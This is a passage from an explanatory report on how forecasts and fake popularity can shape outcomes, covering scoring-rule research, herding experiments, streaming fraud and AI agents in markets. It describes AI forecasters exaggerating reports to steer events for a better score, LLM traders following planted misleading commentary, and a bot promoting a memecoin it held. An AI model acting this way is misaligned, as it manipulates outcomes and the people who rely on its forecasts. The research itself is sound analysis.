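The average penalty is smallest when r is 0.8, so the forecaster should report 80%. That report raises the song's actual chance to 68%. It is 12 points too high, but it lowers the average penalty from 0.24 to 0.232.

A small exaggeration improves the forecaster's score because the square of a small error is tiny, while even a small rise in the song's chance makes the result easier to predict. The overall improvement is only about 3%, so a human expert might not bother, but a training procedure that searches for any improvement in the score could still find it.

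The incentive grows quickly with the forecast's weight:

| Weight of the forecast (α) | Best report | Actual chance after the report | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 61% | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

When the weight is above about 0.44, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty about an event that is far from certain. Similarly, the S-shaped example has two best reports, one just above 0% and the other just under 100%, though the actual chance after that second report is about 93%.

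Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under the squared penalty, the gap between the best report and the actual chance is at most the steepest slope of φ multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. In the worked example, this limit is 0.4 times 30 points, or 12 points, which equals the gap. A forecaster therefore has little reason to exaggerate when its influence is small, and none when its best report is 50%.

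The direction of the error depends on how people react. Chan also models elections in which a confident forecast makes the race closer, because the favourite's supporters decide they don't need to vote. The forecaster then does best to understate the favourite's chance, since a bold forecast would make the result less predictable. Chan proves that in both models, no strictly proper scoring rule makes it best to report p unless p is 0%, 50% or 100%.

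### How far a better scoring rule can help

Oesterheld and colleagues show that if an event has only two outcomes, and the designer knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence, some scoring rule will bring the forecaster's best report as close as desired to the event's actual probability. The rule penalizes errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so that what the forecaster could gain by influencing the outcome is always small compared with the penalty for a wrong report.

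To hold the error to about 0.7 percentage points when the forecast's weight is 0.4, the paper's rule penalizes a small misstatement near 67% more than 100 times as heavily as the same misstatement near 50%. If the weight is 1, the ratio is about 130,000. An AI system trained under such a rule might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%, because errors near 50% would hardly affect its score. The paper proves that every rule with the same guarantee has a version of this problem. Such a rule also favours the highest or lowest fixed point, so the newspaper's AI could report honestly and still have a reason to prefer that the bank collapse.

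With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A forecast with two outcomes can be wrong only by being too high or too low, and the rule's designer can penalise both heavily. With three outcomes, a forecaster can shade a report in many more ways, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that some reaction will always reward one of them. If three songs could top the chart, for example, a forecaster can misstate the second song's chance relative to the third's, and people's reaction may make the first song a clearer favourite. When the forecast's influence is small, the unavoidable error shrinks in proportion to that influence.

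A simulation of forecasts with five outcomes used 948 randomly generated reactions to the forecast, all of them linear. Under the squared penalty, the distance between the best-scoring report and the actual probabilities averaged 0.1. The simulation calculated what a perfect score-maximiser would do and did not test any AI system. Real reactions may look nothing like the random ones.

Whether a trained system would behave like this depends partly on the training method. Some methods adjust the model after each result as if the forecast had not affected it. After a forecast of 60% and a success, for example, they raise the forecast slightly. If these methods converge, they converge to a fixed point. Other methods try different forecasts and keep those that score best on average. This can lead the system to forecast 80% instead of 60% because 80% scores better, even if nobody told it that its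 forecasts have influence. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that developers can also reintroduce steering by accident, for instance by comparing many versions of a model and keeping the one with the best record.

Prediction markets have some natural protection, as long as no trader is very large, because the public forecast combines many people's views. In a simplified model by Oesterheld and colleagues, the market's forecast is an average of the traders' reports, weighted by their capital, so a trader with a tenth of the capital has a tenth of the influence. If the market's forecast has a weight of 0.4, that trader's best report under the squared penalty is at most two percentage points from the actual chance. When all traders are small, the market settles close to a fixed point, though the model does not determine which one if there are several.

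### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The 1954 proofs showed that a correct forecast exists, but gave no practical way to find it when nobody knows the reaction curve. Perdomo provides a method that aims for calibration, which means that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other level. Before each new forecast, the program compares its past forecasts at similar levels with what happened. If the events happened more often than forecast, that level is too low, and if less often, it is too high. The program picks a level at which the past errors cancel out.

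This works for any reaction curve, including one with jumps. In the school example, the program would end up switching between forecasts just below 60% and just above it. About half the students would receive help and have a 70% chance of graduating, and the rest would have a 50% chance. Overall, 60% would graduate, as forecast, but the forecast would be ten points off each student's actual chance.

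Perdomo's own example is more extreme. The actual chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. A program that always forecasts close to 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, because the event happens about half the time. But its forecasts explain none of the variation in the results, and its average squared penalty is about 0.25, the worst possible here. A program that always forecast 0% or always forecast 100% would have a penalty of 0.01, because the event would then almost never or almost always happen, as forecast.

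Hardly any real forecast controls an outcome so completely, but the example shows that a good calibration record doesn't prove that a forecaster is informative or had no influence on the events. Chakraborty and Das's two-voter model led to a similar conclusion about market prices.

Perdomo considers the calibrated forecasts a poor result and argues that a good predictor should steer events, while Oesterheld and colleagues consider steering dangerous because an AI system would be choosing what happens to improve its score. Whether steering is desirable depends largely on whether anyone wants the outcome that the score rewards. A school that predicts which students will drop out hopes to prove the forecast wrong, and it can set that as the goal. A squared penalty doesn't include such a goal, because it is the same for certain success and certain failure.

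### When people act on a price

All of these results depend on the curve φ, which nobody has measured for most forecasts. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) asks when a prediction market's price is likely to change behaviour. A focal point is an obvious reference that people can coordinate around without talking. For example, many donors may privately doubt a candidate but keep giving because they assume that others still believe in the candidate. Each of them can learn from a public price that the doubts are widespread.

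Nechepurenko, a researcher at a company in Dubai, expects the effect to be strongest when the price is easy to see and understand, people find it credible, and changes in it last. The effect should also be stronger when people are trying to anticipate one another and no poll or expert consensus points elsewhere. Interest-rate markets fit this description well. After a high US inflation figure in April 2024, the implied probability of a June rate cut fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day, and traders used the new number to reprice other assets.

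The political examples are less clear. Polymarket's price for Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race rose from about 19% before his June debate with Donald Trump to about 50% the next day, and he withdrew in July. Donors and party officials saw both the debate and the price, and Nechepurenko accepts that the evidence cannot show whether the market hastened the decision.

To separate lasting signals from brief excitement, Nechepurenko proposes an index that multiplies measures of whether a price change persists, whether most trades go in one direction, and whether many traders are behind it. Trump's price rose 11 points after the debate, but only two of those points remained four hours later, which gives a score of about 0.15. After the attempt on his life in July, the price rose by a similar amount and stayed there, which gives a score of about 0.68. These scores are rough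 because Nechepurenko had no direct figures for how concentrated the trading was and assumed the same moderate level each time. No one checked whether donors or journalists responded more to the higher-scoring event.

The index is also vulnerable to manipulation. One-sided buying raises the score, and the penalty for concentration works only if the buying can be traced to one source. An operator who spread the same orders over forty accounts would look like many traders who agree. The operator would still have to keep the price up for hours, which could be expensive if others sold.

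The most accurate market does not necessarily get the most attention. Nechepurenko cites research by Joshua Clinton and Taeyoung Huang on the 2024 elections. It found that 93% of markets on the small exchange PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the most widely quoted of the three. The exchanges differed in many other ways, so this is not a clean comparison of their traders, but it suggests that an inaccurate price can reach enough people to have an influence.

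Most forecasts probably never make themselves come true. Exchanges list so many event contracts that only a few can become widely discussed. Suppose a song is 40,000 streams behind the leader and 5,000 people see the forecast. Each of them would have to play the song eight extra times to close the gap. Even widely reported forecasts may have little effect on the public. Nechepurenko cites David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra's finding that the effects of public forecasts are mixed and often overstated, and concludes that donors, officials and journalists react much more than ordinary voters. If a forecast has almost no effect on the outcome, the best report is practically the same as the honest one, and ordinary scoring rules work as intended.

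The number of people who read a forecast can be a poor guide to its effect, because some readers have far more influence than others. A playlist editor who trusts a forecast about a song can put that song in front of more people than 5,000 fans could. On a video or music platform, the forecast may go mainly to the recommendation software, so it can have a large effect even if the audience never sees it.

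## Whether manufactured popularity becomes real popularity

A high play count can influence listeners much as a confident forecast can, because both suggest that other people like the song. If listeners respond by playing the song, an agent that fakes 10,000 streams gets some genuine ones for free, so the push costs less than calculated earlier. If they ignore the count, the agent has to fake every extra stream it needs.

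Following a crowd is often sensible. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who picks a busy restaurant, assuming the other diners know something about the food. People have long exploited this habit. Theatres had claques, who applauded for pay, and dishonest sellers at auctions use shill bidders, who place fake bids to raise the price.

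### The same songs in parallel markets

Ordinary sales figures can't show how much people copy one another, since a song that is ahead may simply be better. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), addressed this by running several copies of the same market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which all started at zero.

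Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose alone, and the same song's share of downloads could vary widely between worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings.

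Those download counts were all true. In a follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed some of their 12,207 participants false ones. In two worlds, they displayed the true counts at first and then inverted the rankings, so that the most popular song swapped places and counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

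However, Van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* and found that the best song recovered. In the second half of the period after the swap, participants again downloaded it more often than the worst song, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The swap had put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs, and its lead shrank in all 20, though the experiment ended before the recovery was complete. So a false count can bring a song many extra downloads even while its lead is shrinking.

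The same reanalysis covers the 2006 experiments, where some weaker songs got ahead through early luck rather than deception. In 15 of the 16 worlds, popularity matched quality more closely in the second half of the downloads than in the first. In the exception, a song with ordinary results elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that won in every other world.

### When a false lead lasts

Van de Rijt's explanation is that a song keeps its share of downloads only if at least that share of new listeners choose it. Suppose the worse of two songs has 95% of downloads so far. If 55% of new listeners choose it, it is still winning among newcomers, but its share of the total falls, so the next listeners see a less impressive count and even fewer of them choose it. The share keeps falling until it equals the share of new listeners who choose the song, which is a fixed point.

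None of the six earlier studies that van de Rijt reviewed met the condition. In one, people were only slightly more willing to sign a petition with over a million signatures than one with fewer than 100 (67% compared with 62%).

Those studies stopped too early to settle the matter, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 paid participants. They chose between two options in each of seven pairs, including wallpapers, song fragments and film stars running for president. When participants couldn't see how many others had chosen each option, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular one in each pair. Van de Rijt then gave that option a false lead, starting it at 100 to 138 choices against seven to nine for its rival. The first 100 people to see these counts split about evenly. Later participants moved back towards the originally more popular option, which won a majority of the real choices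 in all seven pairs.

This correction favors the better option, but it took time. If the worse option has a false lead of 110 choices and 42% of newcomers pick it, every 100 newcomers reduce the lead by 16, so it takes almost 700 of them to erase it. A contract that settled on the displayed count before then would pay the person who faked the lead. Van de Rijt makes the same point about manipulators in general, who can profit from a temporary distortion even if it later corrects itself.

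The false lead lasted longer when the better option was hard to find. In another version of the experiment, participants saw only what two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same thing, the software recorded that choice automatically. Let s be the worse option's share so far, and c the chance that someone who sees both options picks it. The chance that it gets the next choice is then

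s² + 2s(1 − s)c.

If s is 93% and c is 40%, the result is 91.7%, compared with 40% if both options were always in view. People prefer the better option just as strongly in both cases, but few get to choose it, so the false lead hardly moves. If c is above 50%, the lead grows. This happened with two of the seven questions, the election and a choice between environmental ideas, where false counts persuaded about 54% and 55% of those who saw both options. Only 550 people took part in this version, and the other five questions did not lock in.

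A recommendation feed is closer to this version than to a page that lists every song, because most users never see what the feed leaves out. An agent may therefore gain more by getting a song into the feed than by impressing people who have already found it.

### False starts on real websites

Researchers have also planted false popularity on live websites, without telling users they were in an experiment. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes one such experiment, on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments (MIT News, *How online ratings affect your judgment*). A fake upvote made later upvotes 32% more likely. It also raised comments' final scores by 25% (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*).

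Fake negative ratings on comments had no lasting effect on average. Some readers also voted the comment down, but others voted it back up, and the two reactions cancelled out. If songs work the same way, someone who has bet against a song will gain little from fake dislikes and would do better to promote a rival.

In 2014 van de Rijt and three co-authors published experiments on four other sites. They chose projects, reviews, editors and petitions at random and gave them a small success that they hadn't earned. The results, from *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), were as follows:

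| Site | What the researchers gave | Later success | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A donation | At least one donation from somebody else | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating | Review rated "very helpful" within two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | An award for an editor | At least one other award within five months | 31% | 40% |
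| Change.org (petitions) | 12 signatures | At least one more signature | 52% | 66% |

The gaps persisted until the end of each study. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) reports that planting a donation on Kickstarter projects raised the average number of later donations from 1.11 to 2.49. Larger planted donations did not have a proportionally larger effect. In a follow-up, 32% of projects with no planted donor attracted a real one, compared with 74% of those with one planted donor and 87% of those with four, and the difference between one and four could easily have been chance. The planted donations also did not change how many projects reached their funding goal. Planting a donation would therefore have helped someone betting that a project would get another donation, but apparently not someone betting that it would reach its goal.

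The petition result was the weakest. Petitions given extra signatures went on to collect an average of 2.32 more, compared with 1.74 for the others, a gap small enough to be luck. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, therefore tried again with 400 petitions of their own, all about economic inequality in American states. Each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported it. Leaving out people who signed more than one petition, the average number of new signatures rose from 0.47 with the smallest start to 0.81 with the largest. This effect was real but tiny, at about one extra signature for every 150 supplied at the start.

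In the song example, if each fake stream brings in k genuine ones, a song 40,000 streams behind needs 40,000/(1 + k) fakes to catch up. At the petition rate, k is 1/150 and the agent has to fake about 39,700 streams. At the rate of the first Kickstarter donation, k is 1.38 and about 16,800 would be enough, but the follow-up suggests that this rate applies only to the first donation or so. For a song that already has a large audience, the petition rate is probably the better guide to how people react to the stream count itself.

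The petition result is a poor guide to cases where a song's count affects where it appears, because the planted signatures were too few to put any petition on the site's "Popular" list. Van de Rijt and colleagues expect a much stronger effect when early support also brings a larger audience. A push is therefore more likely to work if it lifts the song past the threshold for a chart or a recommendation.

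### Forecasting a hit before and after it starts

A trader could avoid all this expense by finding the next hit early. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tested how well software can do this with posts on Twitter, where a cascade is the chain of reposts that starts from one message. Their models had extensive data about each author and message, including how the same content had performed before. They scored the models by the share of variance explained,

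R² = 1 − (average squared error of the model) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean).

The best model's R² was below 0.5, so its typical error was more than 70% as large as the error from making the same guess for every post. An earlier model had reached about 0.34. Simulations by Martin and colleagues suggest that better data would improve predictions only to a point, because even slight uncertainty about a post's quality greatly lowers the maximum accuracy. These figures are ten years old and newer software may do better, but the eight music worlds also suggest that accuracy is limited. The songs were identical in every world, so no information about a song could have predicted its exact success in a given one.

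Prediction is much easier once a post has started to spread. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied public photos that Facebook users uploaded in June 2013. They asked whether a photo with a given number of reshares would reach the median final size for photos that got that far, which is about double its current size. Their software was right much more often than guessing, which is right half the time, and it became more accurate as photos gathered more reshares. Fast early resharing predicted further growth, while the photo's content and author became less useful for prediction as reshares increased. When people posted the same photo separately, the copies reached very different sizes, but the first few reshares predicted fairly well which copy would spread furthest.

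Martin and colleagues call predicting later popularity from early popularity "peeking." They don't count it as predicting success, because it explains popularity by earlier popularity. That objection doesn't matter to a bettor if the market hasn't already priced in the early signs.

The harder it is to predict what will become popular on its own, the larger the share of a trader's possible profit that comes from promotion. Suppose ten songs look equally likely to top the chart and a contract on each costs 10 cents. A trader can't profit from forecasting, but promotion that raises one song's chance to 60% adds 50 cents to the value of each contract on it. Now suppose better data show that a song has a 50% chance while its contract still costs 10 cents. A trader can make 40 cents per contract without promoting anything, and raising the song's chance to 60% adds only another 10 cents.

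Unpredictability also makes some kinds of promotion less reliable. If the same photo can spread widely from one account and go nowhere from another, an agent that posts a song from forty accounts can't be sure that any of the posts will catch on. The agent can avoid that risk by faking the count, or by waiting until a song is already rising and then adding the last few thousand streams. The second method uses the kind of forecast that works and needs only a push small enough to afford.

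A false burst of early activity might also mislead other forecasters. Software that treats quick resharing as a sign of growth would count reshares from forty coordinated accounts unless it could detect that they were fake. The price of the contract could then rise, and a recommendation system could start to promote the song, before any listener had been persuaded. Cheng and colleagues did not test their software against fake accounts, so it is unknown how easily such accounts would mislead it.

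### AI-made content and AI readers

In most of these experiments, the artificial boost was just a number or a small gift. AI-generated posts could add arguments, jokes and replies, which might persuade people whom a number would not. One way to test this would be to reuse the parallel worlds of the music experiments, with AI promoting the songs in some worlds and people promoting the same songs in others. That would be a better test than counting AI-made videos in a feed or a page of search results, which only shows how often the platform offers them. A video that appears often may still have few viewers, and one with many viewers might have done as well if a person had made it.

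Popularity also affects what people make. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, 2026) reports that with popularity feedback, participants who created images made less disruptive changes and were more likely to extend existing visual patterns. If false popularity has the same effect, imitations of a song that an agent pushed up the chart for a week could remain after the platform has removed the streams.

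Some of the audience for news and social media is now software. A trading agent can react to a post that no human ever sees, so a manipulator who wants to move a price may need to convince only the agents. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated what might happen in a market with one asset, whose true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Language models traded alongside noise traders (simple programs that placed random orders), and each model received a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value.

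Without misleading commentary, having more models among the traders kept the price closer to the true value. When all the traders were models, the average gap was about $1.30 to $2.10, depending on the model.

The researchers then added eight pieces of commentary to what every model read in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. An agent that relied on this commentary would cut an estimate of $120 to about $90 and, at a market price of $100, sell when it should have bought. The price error now grew with the number of models, and when they made up the whole market it was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three models had done so every time with neutral commentary.

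Errors on this scale require the traders to make the same mistake. If N traders each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ²(1 − ρ)/N + ρσ².

Adding more traders averages out their individual errors but not the errors they share. In a separate test, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of their behaviour that the gap between price and value did not explain. The variance of this part was 0.021 for one model, and averaging over an unlimited number of models would still leave 0.010. With a hundred independent traders, it would fall to about 0.0002. More capable models behaved more alike, and whether they came from the same company made no significant difference. This is an early result based on only 21 pairs of models, but it suggests that a market with many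 brands of trading agent could still be vulnerable to the same set of posts.

The simulation shows that a shared source of misinformation can make traders who normally correct prices distort them instead, but not how often this would happen on a real exchange. The commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower value as well as a false claim, so some of the error may come from obedience rather than belief. Every model read the same eight items each round, whereas real agents have different sources and can check one against another. Each condition was run only three times. The commentary always pushed the price down, so the simulation didn't test whether models would fall as readily for hype.

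The asset's value also didn't depend on what the traders read or did. In that respect the market was more like a contract on snowfall than one on a song's popularity, because posts that mislead trading agents about a song might also reach listeners and change the result. Besides the models, the only participants were noise traders and an automated market maker. On a real exchange, anyone who noticed the models selling a $120 asset for $100 could buy from them, which would limit the error and make the manipulation more expensive to sustain.

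## Fake crowds run for profit, by people and by AI agents

Trading software was reacting to fake crowds years before language models began to trade. In 2014, an unknown company called Cynk Technology briefly reached a market value of $6 billion. *Cashtag piggybacking* (Cresci, Lillo and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to trading algorithms that picked up a fake discussion of the company on social media and invested heavily in its shares. By the time analysts noticed, the investments had turned into large losses.

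Researchers can often show that a crowd was fake but not who profited from it, because fake accounts leave public traces while the trades and payments behind them usually don't.

### Small stocks beside famous ones

Cresci and colleagues collected about nine million tweets from May to September 2017 that mentioned stocks by cashtag (a dollar sign and trading symbol, such as $AAPL for Apple). They found 1,926 peaks, which were hours when a stock's mentions rose more than ten standard deviations above its average. About 60% of the tweets in the peaks were retweets, compared with 23% in the whole collection. Many of them listed a few famous companies next to a long string of tiny ones. Most of the tiny companies traded over the counter, in a market with much looser requirements than the main exchanges.

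There could be an innocent explanation if the companies in each tweet had something in common. To test this, the researchers used entropy, a measure of variety. For a tweet that names X companies, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …) / log₂ X,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of those companies that belong to each industry. H is 0 if all the companies are in one industry and 1 if each is in a different one. In the peaks, the median was above 0.5 even when the researchers sorted companies into just ten broad sectors, and the mix was more varied than in the collection as a whole.

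The companies mentioned in a peak tweet also differed more in size than companies picked at random from the data. Among the over-the-counter stocks, smaller companies tended to appear in the peaks more often. The rank correlation between market value and number of tweets, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.27 for these stocks and 0.35 for those on the New York Stock Exchange.

The researchers then examined all 25,957 accounts that had posted or retweeted in the 100 largest peaks. Their software turned each account's behaviour into a string of characters and looked for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar strings. It classified 18,509 accounts, or 71%, as bots. By May 2018 Twitter had suspended 9,490 of the 25,957. It had suspended 48% of the accounts that the software had called bots but only 8% of the others, which is good evidence that the software was mostly right. About half of the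 suspected bots were still on Twitter months later.

Nobody knows who gained. Anyone who owned the tiny stocks would have profited if their prices rose, and Cresci and colleagues think the bots were probably meant to promote them. But they did not identify an owner or measure whether the prices rose. The bots may have worked for shareholders, for the companies, or for a business that sells promotion by the tweet and doesn't care what happens to the stock.

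### Streams that nobody heard

The money is much easier to trace when a platform pays directly for the fake activity. Michael Smith, of North Carolina, generated hundreds of thousands of songs with AI and used automated programs to stream them billions of times. The scheme ran from 2017 to 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times*. Compton (2026) reports in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* that Smith used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time.

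Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. On 6 October Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The maximum was five years, and prosecutors had asked for closer to four, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* notes that people have described the case as the first American criminal prosecution for AI-assisted streaming fraud.

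Smith's guilty plea establishes that he profited from the bots. The Justice Department says that other musicians lost royalties that should have gone to them.

AI's role was limited to producing the songs. Ordinary automation played them, and Smith ran the business. The large catalogue probably helped hide the scheme. Two billion plays spread over 200,000 songs, for example, would be 10,000 plays per song over seven years, far too few to put any of them near a chart. Smith only needed the platforms to count the plays, so his songs didn't have to become popular or even look popular.

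A bet can make each fake stream far more valuable. If Smith's programs played the songs at least two billion times, he earned at most 0.4 cents per play. In the song example, 40,000 fake streams make 50,000 contracts pay out $50,000. That is $1.25 per stream, about 300 times as much. The bet pays only once, and only if the song reaches first place, but someone with 10,000 working accounts could supply those streams by playing the song four times on each.

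The bettor also has to avoid detection only until the contract settles, whereas Smith's scheme had to go undetected for years. Smith was charged over royalties, not bets, so his case shows that one person could run a large enough fake audience, but not that anyone has used one to win a bet. The "Earrings" contract is closer to an example of that.

### Videos and rumours around open bets

Prediction markets may also give publishers a reason to slant what they publish. Alethea's *Manufactured Odds* (2026) argues that every open contract points to a story that somebody could profit from spreading. Content farms, which produce large amounts of cheap material to earn advertising revenue, already follow trending topics, and many now use AI. A list of open bets shows them which uncertain events people care about enough to bet money on.

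A content farm already covers its costs with advertising, so c(a) in the profit condition is close to zero. Even a small bet could therefore make it profitable to favour one outcome, as long as the slant didn't drive viewers away.

Alethea compared open bets with what people were posting about the same subjects. One was a Polymarket contract on which company will have the best AI model, which had attracted more than $3.7 million in trading. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Alethea counted 13,700 mentions of Google's Gemini in discussions of performance and rankings, 26% of them negative. Anthropic, which makes the rival model Claude, had 8,000 mentions, with nearly five positive ones for every negative one. Surges in criticism of Gemini and praise for Anthropic closely followed the busiest betting periods. Alethea also found two streams of formulaic YouTube videos, one saying Gemini was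 in decline and the other promoting Anthropic.

A simpler explanation for these patterns is that many of the videos appeared when a company had updated a model or suffered an outage, which would make people post and bet at the same time. Anthropic had also led this market since February, so some of the praise may have been deserved. Alethea itself says that the leaderboard's design makes it hard to manipulate votes directly. The videos might therefore have changed traders' beliefs and the price, but they probably did not change the result.

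The example of Beyond Meat, a plant-based meat company, has the same weakness. Alethea counted about 1,500 posts claiming that the company had filed for bankruptcy, which it had not done when Alethea published in May 2026. The posts surged in late March, as did the odds of bankruptcy on Polymarket. But Beyond Meat released its quarterly results at the same time, and it had real financial problems.

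A third example is a rumour that came true. From November 2025 to April 2026, about 1,600 posts said that Tim Cook was stepping down as head of Apple. The posts surged in mid-November, when the odds of his departure were at their highest. In March, Cook denied that he was retiring. On 20 April, Apple announced that he would step down in September. Everyone who had bet on his departure was paid, so the episode is a poor example of disinformation. Alethea worries that the rumour's success will make the next one about a chief executive more believable.

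Sometimes the rumour came before the betting market. The news site The Information predicted that OpenAI would buy Pinterest, and social media accounts repeated this as if it were nearly confirmed. Alethea says the rumour led to an active betting market. The prediction's author had no contract to profit from at the time.

Alethea does not name anyone who both published the content and held the bets. It writes that "No causal relationship is asserted", and describes the incentives of content producers and bettors as "parallel, not intersecting". The content farms presumably earned advertising revenue, which is enough to explain why they made the videos. To show that bets were also a motive, an investigator would need to link a channel's owner to a trading account, and ideally show that the account bought contracts shortly before the videos appeared. Alethea sells companies a service that monitors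 online threats, so it benefits if they take the danger seriously.

### The bot that endorsed GOAT

In 2024 an AI system called Truth Terminal promoted an asset that it came to hold. It posted on X using a modified version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, had previously run Infinite Backrooms, an experiment in which two AI systems talked endlessly about the meaning of existence. In the summer of 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent the bot $50,000 in Bitcoin. He later described the money as an unconditional research grant, according to DL News.

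Before GOAT existed, the bot suggested to Andreessen a token that people could buy only if they had interacted with the bot enough, according to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*. Users formed a small fake crowd by interacting with it as much as they could, in case this qualified them to buy.

On 10 October 2024 somebody launched a token called GOAT, a reference to an invented religion that the bot often posted about. ForkLog reports that the same wallet also launched a token named after the bot's fictional pet. Ayrey wrote that someone other than the bot made GOAT and tagged the bot, which then endorsed it. CoinDesk described the traders' part more bluntly in its headline, *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024). By 16 October the price had risen by 16,000%.

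The people who gained most clearly were those who bought early and sold in time. Whoever launched the token probably did too. The bot's public wallet grew to more than $500,000, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*. DL News reports that another wallet, which Ayrey appears to have created, received hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of GOAT from other investors. Ayrey denied taking part in the launch and said he had kept his own investment "deliberately low". The wallets' value was mostly on paper, because selling that many tokens would have pushed down the price.

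Three days after the launch, Ayrey wrote that people had been airdropping GOAT to the bot, or sending it free tokens. The bot seems to have received them because it was promoting GOAT, though it is unclear whether any arrived before its first endorsement. Once the tokens were in its wallet, every further post about GOAT could raise the value of the bot's own holdings. An outsider can thus give an agent a financial interest in a token by sending some to its public wallet, without asking the agent or its operator.

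Accounts differ on how much freedom the bot had. *An absurdist AI bot* calls the endorsement an "apparently independent choice". Blockworks says in another report that AI wrote the posts but Ayrey approved them, and ForkLog adds that he decided whom the bot interacted with. DL News says Ayrey monitored the posts in case he needed to stop one, and had deleted only two. The endorsement was partly his decision if he approved each post in advance, and even if he only monitored them, he could have removed it and did not.

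The bot plausibly affected the price, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the publicity about it. Blockworks suggests that investors chose GOAT over millions of similar tokens because AI had inspired it, which gave it a story the others lacked. Journalists then spread that story to people who may never have read the bot's posts.

### Posts that mint tokens

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026. It looks like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes, and agents use it through a software interface. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) analysed 2.19 million posts from Moltbook's first 61 days and found that 62.8% were transactional. Nearly all of these were short, formatted messages that claimed, or "minted", a quantity of a token. A program outside Moltbook read the messages and credited the tokens to the accounts that posted them. Accounts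 with a linked crypto wallet could later claim the tokens there. Independent developers introduced this system, and it spread as people configured their agents to take part.

These posts did not need readers, and only 8.2% of them received a comment, compared with 61.3% of conversational posts. They still counted as posts, so they made the network look far busier than it was, even if nobody was trying to fake popularity. On 9 February, the busiest day, agents published 371,221 posts, and 96% of them were transactional. An attention market that settled on Moltbook's daily post count would mostly have measured how many tokens people wanted to claim.

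Of the agents that posted, 63.7% published only transactional posts, 32.7% published only conversation, and just 3.7% did both. Ayan compared what each account posted but did not trace ownership, so these figures do not rule out a scheme in which one person used some accounts to collect a token and others to talk it up.

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of common ownership in Moltbook's first nine days. The largest operation they identified used 136 agent names to post an identical message 2,411 times, about 18 times each, claiming a token called CLAW. They also found 141 accounts with numbered versions of the same name, and a pair of accounts both active in 61 of 64 ten-minute periods. In all, 3,734 agents, or 13.7%, showed at least one sign of coordination.

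The repeated CLAW message is weaker evidence that accounts have one owner than numbered names or matching hours, because the minting system requires a fixed format and two strangers who claimed the same token would post the same text. Zhang and colleagues also include in their count 1,183 agents that reply to themselves, although an account that answers its own posts may have no connection to any other account. The 13.7% therefore probably overestimates the share of coordinated agents, unless many owners hid their connections well enough to go undetected.

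Zhang and colleagues call the CLAW operation the clearest case of financial manipulation on the site. If one person ran all 136 accounts, they may have collected far more tokens than a single account could. But the messages averaged a score of only 1.3, so they attracted almost no attention, and the study does not show what anyone earned from them.

Moltbook's vote counts are also doubtful. The highest-scoring post had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 for every agent in the dataset. Some of those votes may have come from accounts that never posted, but another popular post described a flaw in the voting system and included working code to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues read the high scores mainly as a sign of what engages agents, but some may instead be the result of software voting repeatedly.

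### How much the agents decided

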